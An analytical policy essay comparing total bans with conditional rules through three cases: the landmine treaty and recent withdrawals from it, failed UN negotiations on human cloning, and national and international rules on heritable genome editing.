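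A self-destruct timer does not resolve the objection to the harm a smart mine can do before the timer runs out. Until then, the mine can't distinguish a civilian from a soldier any better than other mines can, and aircraft or artillery usually scatter it on unfenced ground. Self-destruction is also an explosion, and people nearby don't know when it will happen. FCNL quotes a Ukrainian farmer whose land Russian forces had scattered with such mines, and who heard them go off about every 50 minutes through the day and into the night.

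Giving a person control of the trigger does meet this objection, and the treaty already allows it. A soldier watching the ground can fire a charge by remote control and hold back if a child walks past. Although campaigners refused the exception for smart mines, the ban is less absolute than its wording suggests. It forbids a way of setting off explosives, so an army can still lay the same explosives if a person decides when they go off.

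### What the refusal cost and gained

The campaigners' one identifiable loss at Oslo was the United States, and it is uncertain that the Senate would have approved the treaty, with or without the exceptions. Critics usually charge that the campaigners also drove away Russia, China and India, but those countries had not been negotiating, and an exception for Korea would hardly have brought them in.

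American absence from the Mine Ban Treaty still weakened the ban. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration promised Ukraine anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine had given up the right to acquire them by joining the treaty. The United States could not lawfully have supplied them if it had been a party too.

The campaigners gained a simple standard that also influenced countries outside the treaty. The United States last used anti-personnel mines in quantity in 1991, and Amnesty International USA counted only one munition used after that, in 2002. Amnesty also reported that American exports stopped in 1992 and production in 1997, and that 41 of the more than 50 countries that once made mines had stopped production. According to the Stimson Center, the Obama administration promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside Korea and to work towards joining the treaty. The first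 Trump administration dropped that policy, and President Biden restored it in 2022.

The treaty doesn't explain all of this restraint. The export ban came five years before governments signed the treaty, when the campaign was just beginning, and after 1991 the United States fought few enemies against whom mines would have been useful. Stigma is still a plausible part of the explanation, because successive administrations presented their policies as steps towards a treaty that did not bind them.

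The world is still far from the treaty's goal. The 2026 edition of the campaign's annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of them, and half of the civilians were children. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that at least 1,955 people died. The previous year, 6,279 people were killed or injured.

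Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria, with 1,602, account for half of the total, and neither has joined the treaty. The rise in Syria came largely from refugees going home through old minefields. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the year's casualties to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use certainly contributed to the casualties in Myanmar, but the mines that European governments now plan to make cannot have caused any casualties in 2025.

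The same edition found new use by the armed forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve countries. Ukraine is the only one of those five governments that belongs to the treaty. Thailand has accused Cambodia, which is also a party, of laying mines along their border in 2025. Cambodia denies it, and the researchers could not establish who was responsible.

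Parties to the treaty have destroyed more than 53 million mines, by FCNL's count, and the United States keeps about three million. Researchers have long estimated Russia's stock at around 26 million, but Russia publishes no figures. A UN human rights report in June 2026 found mines in at least 58 states and territories, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). Clearance also depends heavily on the United States, which is outside the treaty but has been the largest donor. Its funding freeze in 2025 stalled some programmes, according to Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025).

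### Five governments leave

No country left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first 26 years. In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. With Lebanon joining, the treaty now has 162 parties.

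All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. The Baltic and Polish ministers wanted their troops to be free to use any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern flank, and promised to follow the laws of war. Finland was among the last European countries to join, in 2012, and then destroyed about a million mines.

These governments argued that the threat had made mines worth the harm, and none claimed that mines had become harmless. The war in Ukraine gave them some evidence, since dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in the summer of 2023. But those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, and Russian artillery, helicopters and drones covered them. Of these weapons, the treaty bans only the anti-personnel mines, and it is hard to say how much those mines contributed.

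The ICRC replied that governments write humanitarian treaties for times of war and danger, and that the limited military value of mines still did not justify the harm to civilians. At the parties' annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns, while others denied that any military use could outweigh the injuries. The meeting's final report expressed "regret". New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called the text too weak. Prince Mired of Jordan, the treaty's special envoy, warned that it risked losing its "teeth".

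Both sides still based their arguments on the harm landmines do and their military usefulness, as campaigners had in 1996. The campaign's evidence of harm still held, but its evidence that mines had little military value came from older wars, and these five governments found it less persuasive than the fighting nearby.

They have since begun to rearm. In October 2026 Finland announced plans for a million mines, at a cost of about €100 million, or roughly €100 each, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026). *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the government wants to restart domestic production. Overton objected on behalf of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence that the purchase would endanger civilians and erode international protections for them (*Finland’s plan to acquire one million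 landmines*, 2026). Poland also intends to make mines, and the two countries' plans together total millions, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Lithuania has announced production too. The 2026 report does not list any of the five as users.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because its withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. Instead, in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the operation of the treaty, and argued that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Ukraine had joined.

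International law allows a treaty to be suspended because of such a change, but only in narrow conditions and only if the parties did not foresee it. The argument is weak against a treaty whose first article includes the words "never under any circumstances" and whose withdrawal clause provides for a party at war. Landmine Monitor (2025) called the suspension unlawful. The December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", so Ukraine remains legally bound.

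The treaty has only partly restrained Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) notes that Ukraine was still investigating reports that its troops had used anti-personnel mines around Izium in 2022, when Russian forces occupied the city. The 2026 report lists Ukraine among the governments that used them. The other parties have neither expelled nor punished Ukraine, and the treaty gives them few means of doing so. Ukraine has broken an absolute rule while fighting for its survival, but it remains a member. This may damage the treaty less than a lawful wartime withdrawal that other states at war could copy.

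### The American rule since December 2025

On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew the Biden administration's restrictions. His memorandum for the Department of War (2025), the Pentagon's new name, sets no geographic limits on the use of mines and lets regional commanders authorise it in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. Hegseth argued that mines delay an enemy, channel its movements and let a smaller force hold ground. Blagden's study had not ruled out such tactical uses.

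The memorandum also sets a conditional rule of the kind the campaigners rejected in 1997. American forces may use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them, whether soldiers lay the mines by hand or scatter them from the air. This is stricter than the 1996 protocol, which the memorandum cites as binding. The memorandum encourages the services to buy systems that operators can switch on when a threat appears and off when it passes.

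Hegseth ordered a new policy within 90 days and left these terms in force until he signs it. A month after that deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking what American policy was in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026). It had reviewed images suggesting that American aircraft had scattered anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March. The system, Gator, is also designed to deliver anti-personnel mines, and the letter asked whether any of those had been dropped.

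### Whether a looser rule would have held

A government that wanted anti-personnel mines back could lawfully get them only by leaving the treaty. It could not attach a reservation or suspend the treaty, and an amendment needed two-thirds of the parties. But it could strengthen its border without leaving, using weapons the treaty allowed, such as anti-vehicle mines and charges fired by remote control. Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in. The comparison is rough, because Norway's frontier is short and Finland's runs for more than 1,300 kilometres, but it shows that the threat alone did not force any country to leave.

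The looser amended protocol has kept its members, including the five countries that left the ban, as well as the United States, Russia, China, India and Ukraine. It requires little of governments that want to keep mines, so they have had little reason to leave. The protocol has arguably had some effect on the United States, which gave up mines without timers and still cites the protocol when it explains its policy. It has had no comparable effect on Russia, which has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine while bound by it.

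A ban with an exception for self-destructing mines might have kept the five countries in the treaty, if they were willing to pay for timers. A ban with the wartime exit that the United States wanted would have let Ukraine leave lawfully, but it would have let every other country at war leave too, at the moment when the rule was supposed to protect people. Milder terms would not necessarily have made the treaty last longer, because a softer treaty would have met the same shock in 2022. The worked comparison of a ban and a partial rule assumed a constant chance of lapsing each year, but the real departures came all at once, from neighbours facing the same danger.

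The protocol still binds governments that left the ban, which limited the damage from their withdrawal. Any mines that Finland or Poland lay must be detectable, and must either self-destruct or be kept inside a fenced area that is marked and guarded.

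## Human cloning at the United Nations: a total or a partial ban

At the United Nations between 2001 and 2005, governments that wanted to ban all human cloning refused to accept a partial ban, and the talks ended without a treaty. Campaigners against landmines had also refused to compromise, by rejecting an exemption for self-destructing mines, but they got a treaty.

In reproductive cloning, scientists would put the nucleus of a person's body cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, and a woman would carry the resulting embryo to birth. Cloning for research, often called therapeutic cloning, starts the same way, but after a few days scientists take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it.

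### A treaty on the point of agreement

France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, five years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Almost every government wanted reproductive cloning forbidden. *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, a history by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, explains that the two governments left research cloning for later because they expected no consensus on it. Germany's own law had banned every form of cloning since 1990.

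The objection to reproductive cloning was partly conditional, because it rested on the fact that cloned animals were often born with severe deformities. For many governments it was also categorical. Cuba's delegate said that reproductive cloning would remain irresponsible even when the technique became more precise, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2003). Governments agreed in opposing the copying of a person but disagreed about whether an embryo of around 100 cells has a person's dignity.

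The General Assembly set up a committee on the treaty in December 2001. Early in 2002 the United States opposed the narrow proposal and lobbied other governments to do the same. By that autumn about 40 countries wanted the treaty to cover research cloning, enough to prevent consensus in the Assembly's legal committee, where every member state has a seat. The legal committee postponed the matter for a year.

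The legal committee, like the CCW, worked by consensus only by custom. Germany's delegate, speaking also for France, said in 2003 that the two countries had enjoyed "a clear majority" the year before but had chosen not to push for a vote.

### Why a partial ban looked like an endorsement

Costa Rica led the governments that wanted a total ban, which included the United States, Italy, Spain, the Philippines and Nigeria. The Holy See, a non-voting observer, supported them. By October 2003 Costa Rica's draft had 57 sponsors. They objected mainly on categorical grounds, arguing that an embryo is a human life and that creating one in order to destroy it is wrong whatever the research achieves.

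Supporters of a total ban argued that a government signing a partial ban would endorse the kinds of cloning it didn't prohibit. In the United Nations' *Ethical issues stressed as Legal Committee continues debate on two draft texts* (2004), the American delegate says that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would "essentially authorize" the creation of embryos for destruction.

Governments don't approve of everything they leave legal, but the argument that a partial ban implies approval has more force against a partial cloning ban than against most partial rules. The 1996 mine protocol lets armies lay mines inside a guarded fence, and an army can comply by laying none. If a treaty lets scientists create a cloned embryo but forbids anyone to implant it, they can lawfully only store or destroy it. To someone who regards the embryo as a human being, the treaty would forbid the one act that could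 save its life.

The strength of the endorsement charge also depended on the draft. The original French and German proposal did not cover research cloning. In 2003 Belgium introduced a draft that would have banned reproductive cloning and required each state to ban research cloning, place a moratorium on it or regulate it. Belgium meant this as a concession to governments that wanted one treaty on both kinds of cloning. But the draft let states comply by licensing embryo research, which is closer to an endorsement than leaving research cloning out of the treaty.

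The total-ban side also argued that nobody could enforce a partial ban. It said that laboratories cloning embryos for research would perfect the method for making cloned babies. The Philippine delegate predicted that the laboratories would eventually produce millions of embryos and that no regulation could prevent every one from being implanted. Someone might implant an embryo for money or to "rescue" it. The Holy See's observer added that cloned embryos would be indistinguishable from those created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) (United Nations, 2004).

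These arguments were conditional, because they would no longer apply if laboratories were secure and tests were reliable. Nigeria and Tanzania also made a conditional argument when they warned that researchers would exploit poor women as suppliers of eggs. Like the ICRC in its campaign against blinding lasers, the total-ban side added practical arguments to persuade governments that did not share its premise.

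### The reply from Britain and Belgium

Belgium's delegate said that his draft did not endorse research cloning and left every state free to forbid it. Kenya's delegate answered that human rights apply everywhere despite cultural differences, and that rules on cloning should too.

Britain permitted research on embryos up to 14 days old, under licence. Its delegate called it inconsistent to reject research cloning while allowing IVF and abortion, since IVF and some forms of birth control also destroy embryos. This was a fair challenge to governments that allowed IVF, but it did not apply to the Holy See, which opposes IVF. The delegate also did not address a difference in purpose, which is that IVF clinics create embryos in the hope that some will become children.

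Britain also cited 63 science academies that wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. It argued that adult stem cells were less versatile than embryonic ones, and that research cloning might lead to treatments for incurable diseases. Costa Rica and the United States replied that adult cells would be enough. The medical benefits were still remote. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) dates the first successful cloning of human embryos for research to 2013.

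Belgium and Britain made the stronger argument about enforcement. The countries most capable of cloning were among those least likely to accept a total ban, and Britain said it would neither negotiate nor sign one. The American delegate replied that a few states protecting their biotechnology firms should not paralyse the many that would join. The mine ban shows that a treaty can influence governments outside it, but stigma was unlikely to have the same effect in Britain, where members of parliament had voted by three to one in 2001 to permit research cloning.

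A categorical objection to cloning made compromise harder, but a government that held one could still accept a partial treaty. Austria, whose law forbade every form of cloning, was willing to negotiate a total ban at once or to start with reproductive cloning and extend the ban later. Monaco also preferred a total ban but said it could join a consensus on a partial one, according to a United Nations summary of the debate.

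### One vote in 2003 and a declaration in 2005

On 6 November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, asked the legal committee to adjourn the debate until 2005. The committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the official United Nations chronology, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Belgium, Britain, China, France and Germany voted for the delay, and the United States, Costa Rica, Italy and Spain opposed it. The United Nations press release lists Benin and Côte d'Ivoire as absent. Both had sponsored Costa Rica's draft, and the motion would have failed if both had attended and voted against it.

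The committee did not vote on either draft. The narrow treaty had already stalled in 2002, so the one-vote margin mainly stopped Costa Rica's side from seeking a mandate to negotiate a total ban. The Center for Genetics and Society believes Costa Rica's side had the votes to get that mandate.

On 9 December the full Assembly dropped the two-year delay and decided without a vote to return to the subject in 2004. Britain's deputy ambassador, Adam Thomson, said that supporters of the total ban had "effectively destroyed the possibility" of a ban on reproductive cloning, according to WWRN's *UN Delays Work on Human Cloning Treaty for a Year*.

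In October 2004 the two sides reintroduced drafts similar to their earlier ones. China offered to accept rules on research cloning in the treaty, but this did not end the deadlock. On 19 November the committee avoided another divisive vote by abandoning the treaty and taking up an Italian draft for a non-binding declaration.

The declaration calls on governments to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would make the ban total, or "to the extent that", which would let each government decide which forms of cloning conflict with them. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) shows that delegates read it both ways. The United States welcomed it as a call to prohibit all cloning. Russia voted for it but hoped states would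 still allow research cloning. Britain and China voted against it because others could read it as a total ban.

On 18 February 2005, Belgium tried to replace the disputed paragraph in committee but lost by 52 votes to 55, with 42 abstentions. The committee then approved the declaration by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions. On 8 March the General Assembly adopted it by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. (The Center for Genetics and Society gives 87 votes in favour, but the official record has 84.) Costa Rica's ambassador called the result "a historic step", according to *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human*, published by C-Fam, a group that campaigns against cloning.

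The vote totals poorly reflect what governments thought of research cloning. France and Germany had begun the process together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. Canada and Norway banned all cloning at home but also voted against it, and Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding text. Spain, which had sponsored the total ban in 2003, voted against the declaration as well.

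### Whether the dispute over scope cost the world a treaty

The dispute over scope clearly stopped negotiations from starting. Governments agreed that reproductive cloning should be illegal, and in 2002 a majority was apparently ready to negotiate a treaty banning it. By insisting on a total ban, Costa Rica's side gave up the partial rule that served as the fallback in the worked comparison. But the total-ban side could not have blocked the narrow mandate on its own. France and Germany could have called a vote but preferred consensus because they wanted a treaty that every country would join.

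A mandate might still not have led to an effective treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, had opened a binding protocol against cloning human beings in 1998, but Langlois found that only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it by 2016. The United States called a partial ban unacceptable, so it might not have joined one. As The Washington Times (2003) pointed out, the United States was also asking other countries for a ban stricter than its own law.

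A later attempt at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, offers some evidence of what would have happened without the dispute over scope. In 2008 a group of its independent bioethics experts recommended a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. The group called a treaty premature in 2009 but favoured a binding treaty or moratorium again in 2010. Its draft statement of 2011 left research cloning to national law. Even so, American, German and Brazilian delegates had preferred no new treaty, and UNESCO dropped the idea in 2011. In 2015 government delegates welcomed a renewed recommendation for a ban, but UNESCO had not begun drafting one by 2017.

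Langlois attributes part of this failure to procedure. The experts required consensus, which gave each of them a veto, and their public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. Some also doubted that the supposed psychological burden of being a clone justified a ban. These obstacles would have existed even without the dispute over embryos.

The UNESCO talks were an imperfect test, however. Many participants opposed a treaty in 2008 because they expected the earlier quarrel to start again, and the experts' outgoing chair still blamed disagreement over the status of the early embryo. The dispute over scope probably ruined the best chance of a binding treaty, in 2002. It is much less certain that such a treaty would have been widely ratified or have included the United States.

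### National laws and the absence of cloned births

Governments regulated cloning at home instead. In October 2003 the delegate of Honduras cited a UNESCO count of 54 countries with specific laws on cloning. Britain banned reproductive cloning and licensed cloning for research. Australia banned both in 2002, and France did so in 2004. Japan decided in 2004 to permit research cloning under strict conditions. After the committee's vote in 2005, Britain, China and Japan said the declaration would not change their policies. Langlois notes that most national laws name the transfer of a cell nucleus and so do not cover newer methods, whereas a ban on the birth of a clone by any method would.

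Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced one in December 2002 but never produced proof. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, a more recent review, still finds a broad international consensus against reproductive cloning.

The declaration can't have done much to bring this about, since it was not binding. National bans may have deterred some attempts, but so did the danger. Cloning animals often fails, and opponents and many supporters of human cloning agree that trying it would be unsafe for mother and child. The Philippine forecast that research embryos would be implanted in wombs has not come true either. But researchers could not clone human embryos for stem cells until 2013, so for most of the period there were no such embryos to misuse.

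## Heritable genome editing: permanent bans, moratoria and conditions

Unlike human cloning, heritable genome editing has already produced children. A scientist in China announced the first two in 2018, although dozens of countries had laws or guidelines against the practice. Opponents disagree about whether it should stay illegal permanently or only until it is safe, and existing rules reflect both views.

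Most genome editing uses CRISPR, a technique in which a strand of RNA guides a protein to cut a matching stretch of DNA. The cell's repair of the cut disables the gene or, if scientists supply a template, rewrites it. Doctors already treat patients by editing some of their body cells. For sickle cell disease, they remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them in a laboratory and return them. The patient can refuse the treatment, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

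Heritable editing, also called germline editing, alters an egg, a sperm or an early embryo that a clinic then uses to start a pregnancy. The child carries the change throughout the body and can pass it on. Scientists also edit embryos in laboratories without implanting them, and many countries regulate that research separately.

### The first edited children

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third child was born later. The fathers had HIV, and the scientist had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the children bore the risks of editing for little benefit. The edits also did not reproduce the natural variant that protects some people from HIV.

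A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. He has since resumed gene editing research without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, but many did not object to heritable editing as such. He Jiankui announced the experiment just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that the summit's organisers judged the risks too great "at this time". In the same statement, they called for a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

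### Dignity, heritage, consent and designed children

The Austrian parliamentarian Stefan Schennach argued in *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, that the ban should stand even if the technique becomes safe and effective.

He argues from dignity that enhancing people implies that an unmodified human is worth less. He also borrows a claim from the Council's protocol on cloning, that everyone has an interest in the "essentially random nature" of their genes. But many countries that forbid editing let parents choose among IVF embryos after a genetic test, which also lets someone else decide what a child inherits. An opponent of editing can answer that choosing an embryo is different from rewriting one, but that difference is a weak basis for a prohibition when the edit only restores the version of a gene that most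 people have.

Schennach argues that editing would irreversibly change the human genome, which UNESCO's 1997 declaration describes as the heritage of humanity. But every child is born with dozens of new mutations, so nobody inherits an unaltered genome, and replacing a harmful variant with a common one adds nothing new to the gene pool. Schennach also warns that side effects could end up "wiping out the human race as we know it", but he doesn't describe how. An edit spreads only through the edited person's descendants, so a few thousand births could not have this effect.

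The objection that future people cannot consent to an edit they will inherit is stronger when applied to what happens after birth than to the edit itself. People don't consent to inheriting Huntington's disease either, and parents already make serious medical decisions for young children. But to learn whether an edit was safe, researchers would have to monitor the edited children and later their children, none of whom would have volunteered and any of whom could refuse.

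The last categorical objection is to designed children. One reply is to allow edits against serious disease and forbid the rest. Schennach doubts that this boundary would hold, since doctors who restore a child's lung capacity must decide whether to aim for the average or the best possible. That is a prediction about doctors and regulators, and experience could prove it wrong. A stricter version of the objection does not depend on a prediction. It holds that parents who choose their child's talents treat the child as a product, even if only one family ever does it. This version is properly categorical, but it gives little reason to forbid an edit that prevents a fatal disease.

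Schennach argues for a permanent ban partly because he considers altering the germline "an unbearable risk", since the effects might take generations to appear. Safety data could in principle answer this objection, but the data would take decades to collect.

### Errors, need and social agreement

CRISPR can cut the wrong part of the genome. It can also delete or rearrange long stretches of DNA at the intended site, as studies of human embryos showed in 2020. If editing continues after the first cell has divided, the embryo may become a mosaic of edited and unedited cells. Clinics could test embryos and discard the faulty ones, but a test removes only a few cells. If a tenth of an embryo's cells are unedited and a clinic tests five at random, all five will look correctly edited 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power).

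Better tools may reduce these errors. Base editing, for example, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Defenders of editing can also argue that natural conception produces genetic errors, so demanding that editing produce none would be unreasonable.

Another conditional objection is that hardly anyone needs heritable editing. Schennach notes that 25% to 75% of the children of parents with a single-gene disease normally escape it, so a couple can usually select a healthy IVF embryo. With five embryos, at least one will almost certainly be healthy if each has a 75% chance, but all five will be affected about 24% of the time if each has a 25% chance. Editing could help couples in the second situation, as well as the very few whose embryos would all be affected, such as two people with the same recessive disease. Schennach answers that nobody has a right to a genetically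 related child. He may be right, but governments do not normally outlaw a treatment for that reason alone.

The objection that society has not agreed to heritable editing goes back to the first international summit, in 2015, which made "broad societal consensus" a condition of any clinical use. The summit did not settle how to measure that consensus. The condition is so vague that it could work as a permanent ban, or a government could meet it by declaring that its citizens agree. Legislatures also permit other disputed practices, including abortion, by majority vote without broad consensus.

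### Four rules and their wording

Four texts show how differently lawmakers and scientists have turned these objections into rules. Two are laws and two are proposals by scientists.

| | What it stops | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| **Oviedo Convention, Article 13 (1997)** | Any intervention that aims to change the genes of descendants | An amendment, or a country's withdrawal |
| **US budget clause (since 2015)** | Official review of trials that use heritably modified embryos | Congress leaving it out of a year's budget |
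| **US National Academies' conditions (2017)** | Trials that fail any of a list of tests | A regulator's finding that a trial passes |
| **Moratorium proposed by Lander and colleagues (2019)** | All clinical use for a fixed period | The end of the period, then a national decision on each use |

The Oviedo Convention is a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights that 30 countries, not including Britain, had ratified by 2023. Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only for medical purposes, and only if the aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". Because the second condition concerns only the aim, doctors can still give a cancer patient radiotherapy that may damage eggs or sperm.

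Lawyers can dispute what the same word means. In *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention*, Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019) contend that people often misinterpret the treaty. Parents might say, for instance, that they aim only to have a healthy child and that changes in later generations are a by-product. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee largely closed this loophole in 2022. It clarified in *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* that nobody may use embryos, eggs or sperm altered in this way for procreation.

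The committee left Article 13 itself unchanged, explaining that, given the scientific developments and the ethical issues, "the conditions were not met" for modifying it. This reasoning is a strange defence of a categorical rule because it suggests that better science could help justify a revision. In a report the following year, Schennach asked governments to rule out that possibility.

The American clause restricts heritable genome editing by blocking applications for clinical trials. A company that wants to test a drug or biological product on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The version for fiscal 2026, in the US Congress's *119th Congress Public Law 37*, forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging applications that involve an embryo "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic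 modification". The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never begin. Private laboratories can still edit embryos that nobody will implant.

Congress has to renew the clause every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full Appropriations Committee put it back. Scientific American quoted the clause's sponsor, Robert Aderholt, as saying that embryo editing had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences". That is a conditional reason, but the clause includes no test that would end the prohibition if met. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, defended the clause in *What Rider?* but criticised Congress for making such a decision in a budget bill.

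The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, instead listed conditions for a trial. Their committee's report, *Human Genome Editing* (2017), would allow trials only where no reasonable alternative exists. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Human Genome Editing*, which summarises the criteria, scientists would also need convincing evidence that the gene causes a serious disease or strongly predisposes people to it. Other conditions included changing the gene only to a version common in healthy people, following the families for generations and preventing enhancement. The committee asked for continuing public input but did not require broad social consensus first.

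The Academies' news release was titled *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017). He Jiankui reportedly cited the Academies' report when he sought ethical approval for his experiment. The experiment failed the report's first condition, that there be no reasonable alternative, because sperm washing was one. Conditions protect people only if an independent body checks that they are met, and no such body stopped him.

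In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, called in *Nature* for a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported that countries would agree not to approve clinical uses "unless certain conditions are met". No country would allow any clinical use for an initial period of perhaps five years. After that, a government could permit a particular use if it announced its intention, consulted other countries for about two years, assessed the case openly and found broad agreement among its own citizens. Getz and Dellaire (2019) point out in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* that the proposal did not restrict laboratory research or the editing of body cells.

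Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* replied that a moratorium would not have deterred He, who acted in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. This is probably true of He, but he needed embryologists and doctors, and several foreign scientists knew of his plans. A formal moratorium might have led some of them to report him or refuse to help. Governments never adopted the proposal. The American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up a commission instead, and in 2020 it recommended strict limits on the first uses and left approval to each country.

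### What the national policies forbid

In the widest survey of national rules, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues examined 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant documents, including laws, guidelines and treaties. One of the researchers breaks down the results in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. Of the 78 countries with a policy on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, none explicitly permitted it. Seventy prohibited it outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions and three had unclear policies.

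Countries agreed much less about editing embryos in the laboratory without implanting them. Eleven permitted it, 19 prohibited it, four prohibited it with exceptions, six had unclear policies and 56 had none.

The Center's press statement, *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, says that 70 countries "categorically prohibit" heritable editing. "Categorically" here describes the scope of the bans, not the reasons for them. The survey counts countries that object to the danger together with those that object to the affront to dignity, so it cannot show how many would keep their bans if the method were safe. The documents also vary in legal force. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that guidelines carry no legal penalties and that most existing law predates gene editing. Even so, 75 of 106 countries is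 a high level of agreement, given that the UN had failed to conclude even a treaty against cloning babies.

### Mitochondrial donation and the sharp line

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry 37 genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or after fertilisation, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. They do not edit any genes, but a girl born this way will pass the donor's mitochondria to her children. A ban on heritable changes therefore covers the procedure, but a ban on editing nuclear DNA does not.

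Britain allows mitochondrial donation but not heritable changes to nuclear DNA. A 2008 law stopped clinics from implanting embryos with altered DNA but let ministers make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. The government defined genetic modification as a heritable change to nuclear DNA, so mitochondrial donation did not count. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128. The fertility regulator must still approve treatment for each patient.

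The American clause restricts genetic changes that can be inherited. In 2016 an expert committee supported trials of mitochondrial replacement, at first using only male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria. An FDA spokesman told RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, that the clause nevertheless ruled out such research. The FDA still takes this view in its *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques*. Also in 2016, an American doctor announced the birth of a boy from an embryo created with this technique, which he had transferred in Mexico.

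In July 2025 doctors and scientists in Newcastle published the first results of the British programme in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 22 women who began treatment, seven had given birth to eight babies and another was pregnant. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the levels that usually cause disease. The children were developing normally, although some had had health problems that the doctors did not attribute to the procedure. The study covered only eight young children, so it could not show that the procedure is safe over a lifetime, but it produced evidence that researchers could not lawfully gather in the United States.

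Opponents feared that the exception for mitochondrial donation would lead to others. Schennach cites two researchers, Shoaib Khan and Katherine Drabiak, who argue that the methods used to persuade the British Parliament are now shifting opinion towards editing nuclear DNA. Britain still forbids clinics to implant embryos with edited nuclear DNA, although Australia has joined it in legalising mitochondrial donation. Schennach opposes mitochondrial donation, but the ban he drafted covers only nuclear DNA. A narrower ban was easier for him to defend, and Britain has maintained the same distinction for more than a decade.

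### The ten-year moratorium and the companies

In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Their reasons, set out in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), are mainly conditional: the technique is unsafe, patients have no compelling need for it, and society has not settled the ethics. The organisations also want stronger laws and want institutions to withhold money and equipment from scientists who go ahead anyway.

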